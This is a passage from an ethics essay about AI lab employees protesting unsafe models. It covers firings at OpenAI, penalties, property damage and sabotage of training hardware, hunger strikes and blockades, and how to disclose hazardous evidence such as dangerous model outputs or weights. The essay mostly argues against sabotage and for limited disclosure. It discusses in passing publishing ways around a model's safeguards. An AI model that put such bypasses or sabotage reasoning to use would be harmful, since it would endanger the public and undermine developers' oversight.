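A dissenter can't accept punishment for something she says she didn't do. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. If he is right about the document, he may have had no reason to think he was disobeying anyone. If OpenAI is right, he breached its confidence, but his own account doesn't describe a protest. Either way, it makes little sense to criticise him for refusing to accept the penalty as a civil disobedient would.

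The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 raise the same problem. The company's security team asked Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A week later it fired all three.

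Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reasons for his firing only verbally. Balesni denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, but that she had needed access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. OpenAI says all three broke its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

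Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Disappearing messages look suspicious, but people also use them to protect legitimate conversations. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" for the firings but gave few details.

### Contesting a dismissal

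A criminal court must tell a defendant what she is charged with, hear her defence and decide under laws that apply to everyone. When a company dismisses someone, it may make the accusation, collect the evidence and decide the case itself. An employee who refuses to accept its decision isn't rejecting the judgement of a public body.

The argument from fidelity to law therefore doesn't require the evaluator to accept being fired. If she sues, she is asking a court to apply the law to both sides, which shows more respect for the legal system than obeying her employer does. The Google employees who sued after their sit-ins can make the same argument, as can someone who lawfully asks politicians for help. In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect OpenAI whistleblowers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity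 incidents’*).

She still has to be honest. If she tells reporters that she is giving up her career to warn the public while her lawyers are trying to win her job back, she shouldn't expect much admiration for her sacrifice. She can avoid this by saying from the start that she is willing to lose her job but will challenge a dismissal she thinks is unlawful.

A court's decision in a civil case differs from a dismissal because fidelity to law applies to it, even though the company brought the case. If a judge orders the employee to return files or pay damages, she can appeal, but if she hides her money or ignores the order, she defies a public authority. Fidelity to law doesn't require her to volunteer for penalties that no court has imposed, so she can decline to sign away her right to criticise the company.

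### Penalties too severe to demand

Scheuerman, who in earlier work excused Edward Snowden for avoiding trial, thinks we can't reasonably expect people to accept punishment when they know they risk heavy fines or very long prison sentences. Rawls says that someone who objects to a harsh treason law shouldn't commit treason in protest, partly because the penalty may be more than anyone should reasonably be ready to accept. She can break a traffic or trespass law instead.

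Peter Singer describes civil disobedience as "a plea for reconsideration". If the protester is asking the majority to think again, a few days in jail may be enough to show that she is serious, and ten years seems unnecessary. An evaluator facing a small fine for trespass should therefore usually pay it. If she faced years in prison for leaking a memo, she would have a much better excuse for not giving herself up.

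But it makes more sense to compare the penalty with the harm than to judge it by severity alone. The worst acts usually carry the longest sentences, so a rule that excused people from any long sentence would mostly excuse those who had done the most damage. Aaron Swartz faced up to 35 years for downloading academic articles, which is far out of proportion to what he did, but ten years for wrecking a hospital's computers might be proportionate.

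A maximum sentence can also mislead, because most offenders get much less. Before the evaluator concludes that she can't be expected to stand trial, she should ask a lawyer what sentences people received for similar acts. If the likely sentence is still excessive, that excuses only her refusal to submit to punishment, and she would still owe the public an honest explanation of what she did.

### Whether wealthy dissenters prove less

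Suppose two researchers each give up $2 million of equity to criticise their employer. One has $40 million in total, so she loses 5% of her wealth. The other, like Kokotajlo, loses most of what his family has. His choice is better evidence of conviction, because someone with only mild doubts about the company could easily make hers.

The percentage of wealth lost is an imperfect measure of sacrifice too. A researcher who lost 85% of $40 million would still have $6 million and could live comfortably. The changes she is willing to make to her life probably show more than any sum. Jail may be a fairer measure than money, since a rich person can't get a lost month back, but an employee whose visa depends on his job could lose far more from the same jail term.

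Wealth creates another problem for fidelity to law, because a rich protester who can easily pay any fine might treat it as a fee for breaking the law. If she plans to hold a sit-in every month and pay each time, she shows little respect for the rule she is breaking. But if she turns up in court, explains herself and takes the decision seriously, she shows the same fidelity to law as a poorer colleague who does the same.

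Rich people's warnings deserve no less attention than other people's. A sacrifice is evidence that someone believes what she says, but it isn't evidence about whether a test was sound. A wealthy researcher who publishes strong evidence should persuade us more than a poor one who has ruined himself over a weak case.

### Leniency and equal treatment

Even if protesters must submit to the courts, the courts may have a duty to be lenient. Dworkin thinks the state has a "special responsibility to try to protect" civil disobedients when it can do so without great damage to its other policies. In his view, prosecutors should sometimes drop the case and otherwise avoid the most serious charge available, and judges should give light sentences. Rawls agrees that courts should reduce the penalty, or sometimes suspend it, when the principles behind the constitution can justify the protest.

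Brownlee proposes two legal defences. One would excuse people who broke the law out of deep and sincere conviction. The other would extend the defence of necessity to protesters who respond to a threat to people's basic needs, provided their response is reasonable and involves no more disobedience than it has to. The evaluator could use the first by showing that she was sincere. For the second, she would have to persuade a court that the model was a real threat, and experts might disagree about that.

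Kent Greenawalt sets out the case for treating protesters like everyone else who breaks the same law. A ban on trespass applies whatever the trespasser's reason. Any rule that let officials excuse justified protests would also lead them to excuse some unjustified ones. Even when officials judged correctly, other people might expect the same treatment for a worse cause. There are even arguments for harsher sentences, because protesters break the law publicly and may inspire others to copy them.

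Leniency also makes it easier for judges to favour causes they like. A judge who fears AI might let the evaluator off and jail someone who occupied the same lobby to demand a faster release. But judges could give either protester a lighter sentence for acting openly, hurting nobody and coming to court, without deciding whether the protester was right. That would preserve much of what Greenawalt wants, because people who behaved the same way would get the same treatment.

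Prosecutors and criminal judges can soften criminal penalties or drop a trespass charge, but they can't make the company give the evaluator her job back.

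## Whether damaging property or halting AI work can be nonviolent

A judge would have less reason to be lenient with the evaluator if she smashed the lobby doors instead of sitting in front of them. Most accounts of civil disobedience require nonviolence, meaning that protesters must not injure people. Rawls rules out acts "likely to injure and to hurt", which leaves open whether breaking a door counts as violence. Philosophers also disagree about how much coercion protesters may use.

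### Three views of property damage

Abe Fortas and the political theorist William Smith treat all property damage as violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for this view. Classical liberal thought treats a person's property as an extension of the person, and people who destroy property may go on to hurt someone. John Locke relied on both reasons when he argued that a man may kill a thief who hasn't touched him, because the victim can't know what else the thief would take.

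This view is easy to apply, but it groups very different acts together. A man who burns his own draft card and a man who burns a cross to terrify his Black neighbours have both destroyed property. So have a looter who smashes a shop window and the Yale janitor who, in 2016, smashed a stained-glass window that showed enslaved people in a cotton field.

Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent action, and Candice Delmas treat property damage as separate from both violence and nonviolence, and would judge each case on its merits. On their view, an employee who wrecked an empty server room would not have been violent, but she would still have to justify what she did.

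Tony Milligan and William Scheuerman think protesters can damage property and remain nonviolent if the damage is minor and clearly related to their message.

People can easily disagree about both conditions. In 2023 two climate activists left painted handprints on the case and base of a Degas sculpture in Washington. More than 1,000 people signed a petition for one of them, Joanna Smith, and the accompanying letter said the protest had damaged no property (Michigan Public (2024)). Prosecutors put the damage at about $4,000, and the judge sent her to prison for 60 days. In a British case about paint on private jets, Jennifer Kowalski said she had acted out of love for the singer Taylor Swift and wanted to show her the harm such jets do. The judge rejected this and said Kowalski knew how much publicity Swift's name would attract (Judiciary of England and Wales' *Sentencing Remarks R v Kowalski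 MacDonald* (2025)).

The three views can lead to the same verdict on a particular act, so the dispute is partly about the word "violent". But people tend to turn against protests they hear described as violent, and the police tend to respond more harshly. A company therefore benefits from calling a broken door violence. Asking who could have been hurt and what the damage was for is a better way to judge the act itself.

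### The Plowshares activists

The usual example of nonviolent property damage is a 1980 protest by eight Christian pacifists, who called themselves the Plowshares Eight after the biblical prophecy that people will beat their swords into ploughshares. That September, they entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, hammered on two nose cones made for nuclear warheads and poured blood on documents. A court sentenced them to up to ten years in prison. After a decade of appeals, another judge reduced the sentences to time served.

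Milligan and Scheuerman can easily count this as nonviolent. The activists injured nobody, and denting two nose cones did not change the size of the American arsenal. The damage also conveyed their message, since anyone who knew the verse could understand why they used hammers. Fortas would still call it violence. Sharp and Delmas would ask whether the activists had endangered any guards or workers, and whether the cause justified the damage.

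In 2012 an 82-year-old nun, Megan Rice, and two other activists broke into Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium. They hammered on a building and spray-painted it, and Rice offered food to the guard who found them. Prosecutors first charged her with trespass but later added sabotage, and she received 35 months in prison, according to *84-Year-Old Nun Sentenced to 35 Months in Prison for Protest Break-In*. In 2015, after the three had served about two years, an appeals court threw out the sabotage convictions because the government had not proved that they meant to interfere with national defence.

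The appeals court's reasoning suggests that Plowshares is hard to cite in defence of sabotage, since the activists' damage is easy to excuse largely because it stopped nothing. An AI employee who hammered an obsolete chip in front of reporters could fairly compare herself to them, but one who destroyed enough hardware to prevent a launch would need a different argument, because the damage would no longer be minor.

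### Malm's argument for sabotage

The Swedish writer Andreas Malm argues for damaging property in his political essay *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He claims that fossil fuels kill people and that equipment built today will burn them for decades. Years of marches and petitions haven't stopped companies from building more of it. Malm adds that climate activists forget that the suffragettes and the opponents of apartheid, whom they admire, destroyed property as well as marching. He concludes that some activists should damage new fossil-fuel equipment so that investors stop paying for it and governments eventually ban it.

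Malm concedes that destroying property is violence, but he thinks it differs in kind from violence against people, since nobody can be cruel to a car. He rules out attacking people or destroying things they need to survive, such as a family's water supply.

An AI employee could adapt this argument to say that if a new model might kill millions of people, the computers that train it deserve no more protection than a pipeline.

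Critics can reply that the historical record doesn't show which tactics worked. British suffragettes suspended their campaign of property damage when the First World War began in 1914, and women over 30 got the vote in 1918. Supporters of sabotage can argue that politicians feared the campaign would resume, while opponents can answer that women won the vote after it had stopped.

Another reply is that sabotage drives supporters away. Delmas's *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society* summarises research which found that violence at protests reduces turnout, increases repression and makes observers more sympathetic to the other side. She isn't convinced that this settles the matter. ACT UP, a group that campaigned for people with AIDS, damaged private property and spattered a drug company's walls with fake blood, and it still drew attention to the epidemic. Delmas also suspects that such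 tactics backfire partly because people expect them to, and so won't join a movement they think others will reject. That may be so, but ACT UP also used many lawful tactics, so its success doesn't show that the damage helped.

Sabotage can also lead to a long prison sentence and achieve little. Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, whom Malm admires, damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline and then confessed publicly in July 2017. Oil was already flowing through it by then, and Reznicek was later sentenced to eight years in prison.

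The argument is weaker for AI than for fossil fuels. Scientists agree that burning oil warms the planet, so Malm can say with some confidence what a new pipeline will do. AI researchers disagree widely about whether a new model endangers anyone. Malm also calls for property damage only after decades of failed campaigning, whereas the largest staff appeal for a way to slow AI development dates from July 2026.

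### Forcing a result without breaking anything

People can coerce others without damaging anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Guy Aitchison's definition of coercion as interference in someone's choices "with the aim of compelling" them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A boycott, strike or blockade can fit this definition.

These tactics can do more harm than vandalism. Joseph Raz pointed out that a legal strike by ambulance workers may have much worse consequences than a little broken glass. In 2024 protesters stopped traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge to denounce American aid to Israel. ABC7 San Francisco's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters found guilty on lesser charges* (2026) reports that a San Francisco jury found seven of them guilty of false imprisonment in July 2026. Spray-painting the bridge would have done less harm to a driver stuck there with a sick child.

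David Lefkowitz and Kimberley Brownlee allow people engaged in civil disobedience only to persuade. This rule keeps civil disobedience compatible with democracy, since a minority that can force the majority to give in has taken the decision away from the majority.

Martin Luther King Jr. thought nonviolence could persuade and coerce at once. "Nonviolent coercion always brings tension to the surface," he wrote. During the Montgomery bus boycott, Black passengers stayed off the buses for over a year, which cost the bus company much of its income. White violence against the boycotters also made people elsewhere ashamed of segregation. The city desegregated its buses because the Supreme Court had ruled against bus segregation, so a public authority still made the decision.

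King's view seems better for disputes with companies. Lefkowitz and Brownlee have a strong point when protesters try to coerce an elected legislature, but managers are not elected, and they may ignore an appeal to conscience that would cost them money. Staff who stop work until managers agree to an independent review are pushing for negotiation, as King did. If they instead say they will never let the company train another model, they leave nothing to negotiate.

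It also matters whose choices a protester restricts. If the evaluator goes on strike, her colleagues can carry on without her, but if she blocks the door, she stops them from working whether or not they agree with her. The philosopher Alex Gourevitch defends coercive strike tactics of that sort, but he has in mind oppressed workers who can't win by withdrawing their labour because their employers can easily replace them. Leading AI researchers are much harder to replace, so they have less need to block anyone's way.

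### Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Most people who have protested outside AI companies did not work for them. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist from Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could cause extinction and call for an end to its development. After 30 days without a response, he stopped because his body "was beginning to shut down", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

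Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office the same month. They asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did too. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet stopped about a week later. Hassabis made no such promise.

A hunger strike damages no property and hurts only the striker, but philosophers disagree about whether it is nonviolent. Gandhi, who fasted many times, thought that hunger strikes were coercive and violent, while fasts meant to exert moral pressure were persuasive and nonviolent. The difference depends on what the faster wants from the other person. Gandhi could have approved if Hassabis had made the promise because the fast led him to reconsider, but if he had made it only to avoid blame for a death, the strikers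 would have coerced him.

The DeepMind demand was easier to grant because it asked the company only to say that it would stop if its rivals also agreed to stop. Amodei could not have met the demand to call for an end to AI development without opposing his own company's business. When a demand is that large, a hunger strike works mainly as a message to people other than its target.

### Stop AI's blockade and the necessity defence

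Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on AI development, and police have arrested several of its members at blockades and other protests since 2024. On Saturday, 22 February 2025, some members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain (San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*).

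The protesters seem to have damaged nothing, so the blockade would count as nonviolent under all three views of property damage. But they did more than appeal to the public, which they could have done from the pavement. The chain added force, and perhaps some danger if anyone inside had needed to get out quickly. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, accused them of endangering public safety.

One of the protesters, a retired teacher called Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial in 2026. She pleaded not guilty and relied on the defence of necessity, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. In California, a defendant who uses it has to show that:

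- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil
- she had no adequate legal alternative
- her act didn't create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid
- she believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too
- she hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency herself

Her lawyer subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evidence about the risks of AI, but the court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that the jury rejected her argument in June and found her guilty of four misdemeanours.

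The judge dismissed one charge, interfering with a business, because of free speech concerns. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters (Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). She was probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI.

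Jurors don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't show that they thought AI was safe. They could have accepted everything Russell said and still convicted her, because chaining one door on a Saturday could not have prevented a catastrophe. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court held that defendants can never use the necessity defence for indirect civil disobedience. It reasoned that such protests rarely prevent the harm and that protesters can always lobby Congress instead. That ruling didn't bind the California court, but its reasoning explains why the defence seldom works for protesters.

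The defence would fit the evaluator's case better if she shut off a model overnight to stop a customer from building a weapon. She could then argue that there was a particular danger, that her act ended it and that she had no time to do anything else.

In November 2026 a London jury cleared five climate activists of conspiring to smash the windows of Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”* (2026). This is the activists' own account, and the jurors may have acquitted them without approving of breaking windows.

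### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Prosecutors say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw it and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. His charges include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard (Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026)). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

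Groups that campaign against AI risk condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, and none explicitly called for violence.

The attack on the house wouldn't count as nonviolent on any plausible account, even though the only physical damage Newsmax describes is to a gate. Fire can spread, and people were at home. Locke's worry is most convincing here, because a guard watching a gate burn can't tell where the attacker intends to stop.

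Prosecutors also say that Moreno-Gama carried a document in which he wrote that he must act to "show that I am fully sincere in my message", but sincerity does not prevent a person from doing something terrible.

IBTimes UK, citing The Guardian, reports that Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner disappeared in November 2025 after the group argued over whether to remain nonviolent, and that people feared he might attack OpenAI employees. The group says it still uses only nonviolent methods.

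### Hardware, models and training runs

AI staff could do far more damage than any of these protesters, because they work inside the companies. Suppose the evaluator considers destroying the computers that train the next model, deleting the model or interrupting its training. (She would have further problems if she acted secretly.)

Destroying the computers is the clearest case of property damage. It would cost the company too much to count as minor, so she could not use Milligan and Scheuerman's defence. She would have to be sure that nobody could get hurt, which is difficult in a building full of electrical equipment. Data centres often serve many customers, and one might be a hospital. Malm's limits would forbid the damage if patients depended on those machines.

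Deleting a model involves no physical force, so it isn't violent on Rawls's description, but it could do more harm than breaking a window. If the company has another copy, she achieves very little. If it doesn't, she destroys years of other people's work, cuts off every customer who relied on the model, and takes it away from safety researchers, who need it to study what went wrong. In her own case, nobody could then repeat the test whose result the company left out.

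Interrupting a training run is more like a blockade. Developers regularly save their progress during training, so they can usually restart from a recent copy and lose only some time and money. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn of 2026 and then resumed. An interruption is easier to defend than destruction because managers can reverse it if the employee turns out to be wrong. But because training can resume, an interruption prevents a catastrophe only if someone uses the delay to make the model safer.

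Rivals limit what any of these acts could achieve. Suppose her company is two months ahead of its nearest competitor and she sets it back by six months. The competitor will reach the same point in two months, so the world gains two months at most, and the new leader may be less careful. Rivals matter less if the danger comes from a fault in one company's model, because keeping that model off the market helps even when other companies carry on. Local campaigns against data centres have similar limits. Pi and colleagues mention campaigns that blocked projects in Indiana and Missouri, but a developer can often build somewhere else.

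Third parties have some protection when people stop work openly. American unions must give hospitals ten days' notice before a strike, so that managers can arrange care for patients. AI staff could likewise warn customers, keep security monitoring running and leave every file intact. Some employees may have the authority to stop an unsafe training run, and using that authority would not be disobedience. If an employee without it stopped a run and told her managers immediately, they could check her evidence, but they could also restart the run the next morning. If enough of her colleagues refused to restart it, they could delay it for much longer without damaging anything.

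## How to disclose evidence of danger without spreading it

If the evaluator stops a training run, her managers can restart it the next morning unless she convinces somebody that the model is dangerous. Her most convincing evidence is the model's answers about making a biological weapon, but those answers might also help someone make one. So even after deciding that she may disclose something, she has to work out which parts of her evidence to show and to whom.

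### Why true information can be dangerous

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types Bostrom lists matter most to AI staff.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a skilled person to cause harm. Even knowing that something is possible can help an attacker, who then has reason to think that trying to copy it could be worthwhile. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to an especially potent idea, even one that is already public. A warning about the most promising way to do harm saves an attacker from searching through countless others.

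Almost any warning poses an attention hazard. If the evaluator announces that a particular model gives good advice on pathogens, she also tells attackers which one to use. But Bostrom adds that clumsy secrecy often backfires. Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, and it became a bestseller.

### What each kind of evidence proves and enables

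AI staff may hold several kinds of evidence, which run here roughly from the least hazardous to the most.

| Material | What it can prove | What it could enable |
|---|---|---|
| Memos and records of decisions | Who knew about a result, and why they left it out | Usually very little, unless they quote dangerous details |
| Test scores | That a published report omits or misstates a result | Little technical help, though they show which model is worth misusing |
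| Transcripts of dangerous outputs | That the model gave real help, if the reader is an expert | The harm itself, if the answers are correct |
| Technical methods, such as training code | Little about recklessness, unless the method itself is unsafe | Faster work by less careful developers, or ways around safeguards |
| Model weights | What the model can do, if the reader can test it | Every dangerous use of the model, without the company's safeguards |

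The material that is safest to disclose is often the best evidence of recklessness, because recklessness depends on what people knew and what they did about it. A memo with instructions to withhold the pathogen result until after the launch would prove more about their conduct than hundreds of pages of test transcripts. The transcripts become necessary when the company says the test was unsound, since nobody can settle that dispute without examining them.

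Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are at the other extreme. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse. The company can't block those users or get the copies back. Yet the weights don't show whether managers knew about the danger or honestly distrusted the test. A regulator can check what a model on sale can do by questioning it through the company's servers.

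An employee who released a model's weights to protest against a reckless launch would be releasing a more dangerous version of the same product. Some people think developers should publish weights despite the risks, so that independent researchers can study them and a few companies don't control the technology. But she can hardly rely on that argument if she believes this particular model could help kill thousands of people.

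### What Ellsberg held back

Daniel Ellsberg had worked as an analyst on the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. In 1971 he leaked about 7,000 pages of it to the New York Times because it showed that the government had deceived the public about the war. He leaked 43 volumes but withheld four others, according to *National Archives NARA Releases Pentagon Papers* (Prados, 2011). Those four dealt with diplomacy, including thirteen major peace contacts and initiatives, and University of Texas Press notes that Ellsberg himself conceded that they were especially sensitive. The war was still going on, and publishing them might have made it harder to end, while the other volumes were enough to expose the deception.

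Ellsberg also started with a small audience. *Daniel Ellsberg's Efforts to Release the Pentagon Papers to Congress*, an extract from his memoir, describes how he gave nearly everything he had to Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright saw little chance of holding hearings. Senator George McGovern agreed to read the papers into the record, then changed his mind a week later. Ellsberg turned to the Times when there seemed to be no way to release the papers through Congress.

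Ellsberg soon lost control of the papers. He let the Times reporter Neil Sheehan read them and take notes, but refused to give him a full copy until the newspaper had decided to publish. According to Ellsberg's account in *Daniel Ellsberg's Relations with Neil Sheehan, as Told in "Secrets"*, Sheehan waited until Ellsberg was out of town, let himself into the apartment where the papers were and copied them all. By the time Ellsberg agreed to hand over a copy, the Times had been working from its own for more than a month. The Intercept (2023) also reports that Sheehan lied to him. If Ellsberg had included the diplomatic volumes and asked Sheehan not to print them, he would have had to rely on Sheehan's word.

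Ellsberg was not always so careful. He told an interviewer in 2017 that he had also copied material about American nuclear war plans and had intended to release it, according to Boise State Public Radio (2023). Voters have good reason to want to know how their government would fight a nuclear war, but an enemy could use the same information.

The case also suggests that an insider shouldn't accept without question her employer's view of what is too dangerous to publish. The government gave the Supreme Court a secret brief listing what amounted to eleven secrets in the papers that it said needed protection. Analysts at the National Security Archive, a research group, later compared the brief with the papers and found these claims "exceedingly thin even in 1971", Prados writes. An AI company could likewise call a memo hazardous when it is only embarrassing. The evaluator has to judge the danger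 herself, preferably with help from a specialist who has no stake in the launch.

Her problem is harder than Ellsberg's in two ways. Diplomatic secrets become less important over time, and the government fully declassified the four volumes in 2003, but a method for making a pathogen may still work decades later. Ellsberg could also withhold the most sensitive material by leaving out whole volumes, while in a transcript, the sentence that proves the danger may also contain the information someone would need to cause harm.

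### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 an American magazine, The Progressive, sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, about how hydrogen bombs work. It asked the department to check the technical details. The magazine said Morland's information was already public. The department offered to help rewrite the parts it considered secret. The magazine decided to publish the article as it was, and the government sued.

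In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, federal judge Warren (1979) blocked publication of the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear weapons. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb like this in a basement, but thought the article might save a medium-sized country from wasting time on designs that wouldn't work. He gave the example of French physicists who overlooked a basic point about chain reactions in the late 1930s, a mistake no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also thought that some of the article's concepts were not public, and that picking out and combining the relevant facts had taken skill. Information can therefore be hazardous even if it falls far short of full instructions.

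Warren relied heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but people could later correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war.

That argument seems to favour secrecy whenever someone can describe a large enough disaster. It is also less decisive for the evaluator, since people might die if she keeps quiet. It still gives her a reason to begin with a limited disclosure, because she can reveal more later but can't take back what she has revealed.

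The magazine had a better argument than Warren's reply suggests. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that the country could not rely on secrecy for its security, and the technical details were evidence for this if an outsider could work out the design. An AI employee might similarly want to publish a way around a model's safeguards to prove that they don't work. She could instead show it to a few independent experts, who could publicly confirm that it works without explaining how.

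Warren had suggested something like this before issuing the order, when he offered to appoint five mediators with security clearance (two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge). The two sides did not agree to it. Other newspapers then published the secret information, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

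Only a country with advanced industry could have used Morland's article to build a bomb, whereas a small group might be able to use instructions to make a pathogen. The judge could also rely on a federal statute that defined which facts about nuclear weapons were restricted, but AI staff have no comparably clear list of dangerous model outputs.

### Telling the maker first

Computer security researchers face a similar problem whenever they find a flaw that criminals could use. Many follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately, give it time to fix the flaw and then publish what they found. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. In 2025 it also began announcing early on that it had reported a flaw, naming the product and the deadline without describing the flaw.

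The deadline matters as much as the private report because it means the company knows the public will eventually find out. Without a deadline, the company could thank the researcher and do nothing. The early announcement lets customers ask questions in the meantime.

But the evaluator's managers already know about her result, so she needs to reach someone who can overrule them. An AI company may also be unable to fix a model as fully as a software maker fixes a flaw, because users keep finding new ways around its safeguards. And publishing the details of a software flaw does little harm once most people have installed the fix, while details about a pathogen remain dangerous even after the company has stopped the model from giving them. She can copy the private report and the deadline, but she should never publish everything as the last step.

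### The rule of least disclosure

These cases support a rule that this section calls least disclosure. A dissenter should disclose the least hazardous material that can establish her claim, to the smallest audience able to judge it and act on it. She should widen the disclosure only if that audience fails to do so.

A short disclosure can be more dangerous than a long one. Officials in George W. Bush's administration exposed Valerie Plame as a CIA operative to discredit her husband. Delmas says this endangered her life and was unjustifiable. Ellsberg leaked thousands of pages, yet he seems to have caused far less danger than those officials did by revealing one name.

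Each additional recipient makes a file more likely to spread, because any of them might lose it or pass it on. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that the file spreads is about 5% with five recipients and about 87% with 200.

Someone qualified to judge the evidence may have no power to act on it. A biologist could examine the transcripts and tell a regulator whether the answers would help a novice, and the regulator could then act without reading the transcripts.

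If an audience doesn't respond in the time left, refuses to examine the evidence or has no power to act, the evaluator may approach more people, but she should usually show them less of it. A regulator might need her scores and test design, while newspaper readers need to know only that the company left out a result and that the regulator did nothing about it.

Delmas makes a similar demand of people who leak government secrets, and thinks Edward Snowden met it. He gave the NSA's files to journalists, who edited them before publication, instead of putting them online himself. That was reasonable for surveillance files, but it would be a bad way to handle instructions for a weapon, because the journalists would have to receive the instructions before they could remove them.

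### Whether anyone believes a careful warning

A warning that leaves out the evidence may sound like a rumour. When Fulbright asked Ellsberg for one revelation that would attract wide attention, Ellsberg replied that no single page would do it. He thought a reader might need a thousand pages to see how often officials had privately doubted the war while escalating it and deceiving the public. Kumar and Santoro ask whistleblowers to be as informative as possible, and they could object that disclosing only the minimum leaves people without facts they need.

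The evaluator can address much of this by giving precise details about the company rather than the weapon. She can disclose the date of the test, the score, the threshold the company had set and the names of the managers who received the result, none of which helps anyone make a pathogen. If she has shown the transcripts to a qualified expert, the expert can confirm her account.

Some people will still not believe her. The company can say she misunderstood the test, and she can't publish the answers to prove it wrong. She should accept some loss of credibility, because people may die if she publishes them. But the company shouldn't benefit from her restraint. If it claims the transcripts would clear it, it can show them to an independent expert.

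### Whether a closed audience can be trusted

A company can influence a small audience more easily than a large one. In late 2025 Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. A government office may want good relations with the industry, or fear that strict enforcement will drive companies away.

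Ellsberg recalls that Norvil Jones, an aide to Senator Fulbright, worried that the government might withhold classified material from the whole Senate if Fulbright's committee published the Pentagon Papers. An outside evaluator who depends on a company for access to its models is in a similar position. He may keep quiet about one bad result so that the company will let him test the next model.

Small audiences can leak too. McGovern promised not to discuss the papers with anyone, then consulted his friend Gaylord Nelson, another senator, who guessed that Ellsberg was the source.

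These are good reasons to tell two bodies that are independent of each other and of the company, and to give both a deadline. If neither acts, the evaluator can make their failure public. She could say she gave a regulator evidence of a serious omission on a certain date and has heard nothing since. That puts pressure on the regulator without helping an attacker, whereas publishing the transcripts would put the public at risk.

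The objection is strongest when every official body is corrupt or under the company's control. Even then, it supports sharing memos and scores more widely but doesn't show that the public needs the dangerous details.

### Who can receive hazardous evidence

The European Union's AI Office has the clearest official channel, an anonymous tool that Transformer describes as a secure way to report concerns. The office also supervises general-purpose AI models, so it is better placed than most authorities to judge a test result.

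California's Attorney General would keep the evaluator's report from the public but may share it with other officials. If the evaluator attaches her transcripts, people she doesn't know may receive copies. The state's AI law also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. That term mostly covers harm that has already happened or a model that has escaped control, so an omitted test result probably wouldn't count.

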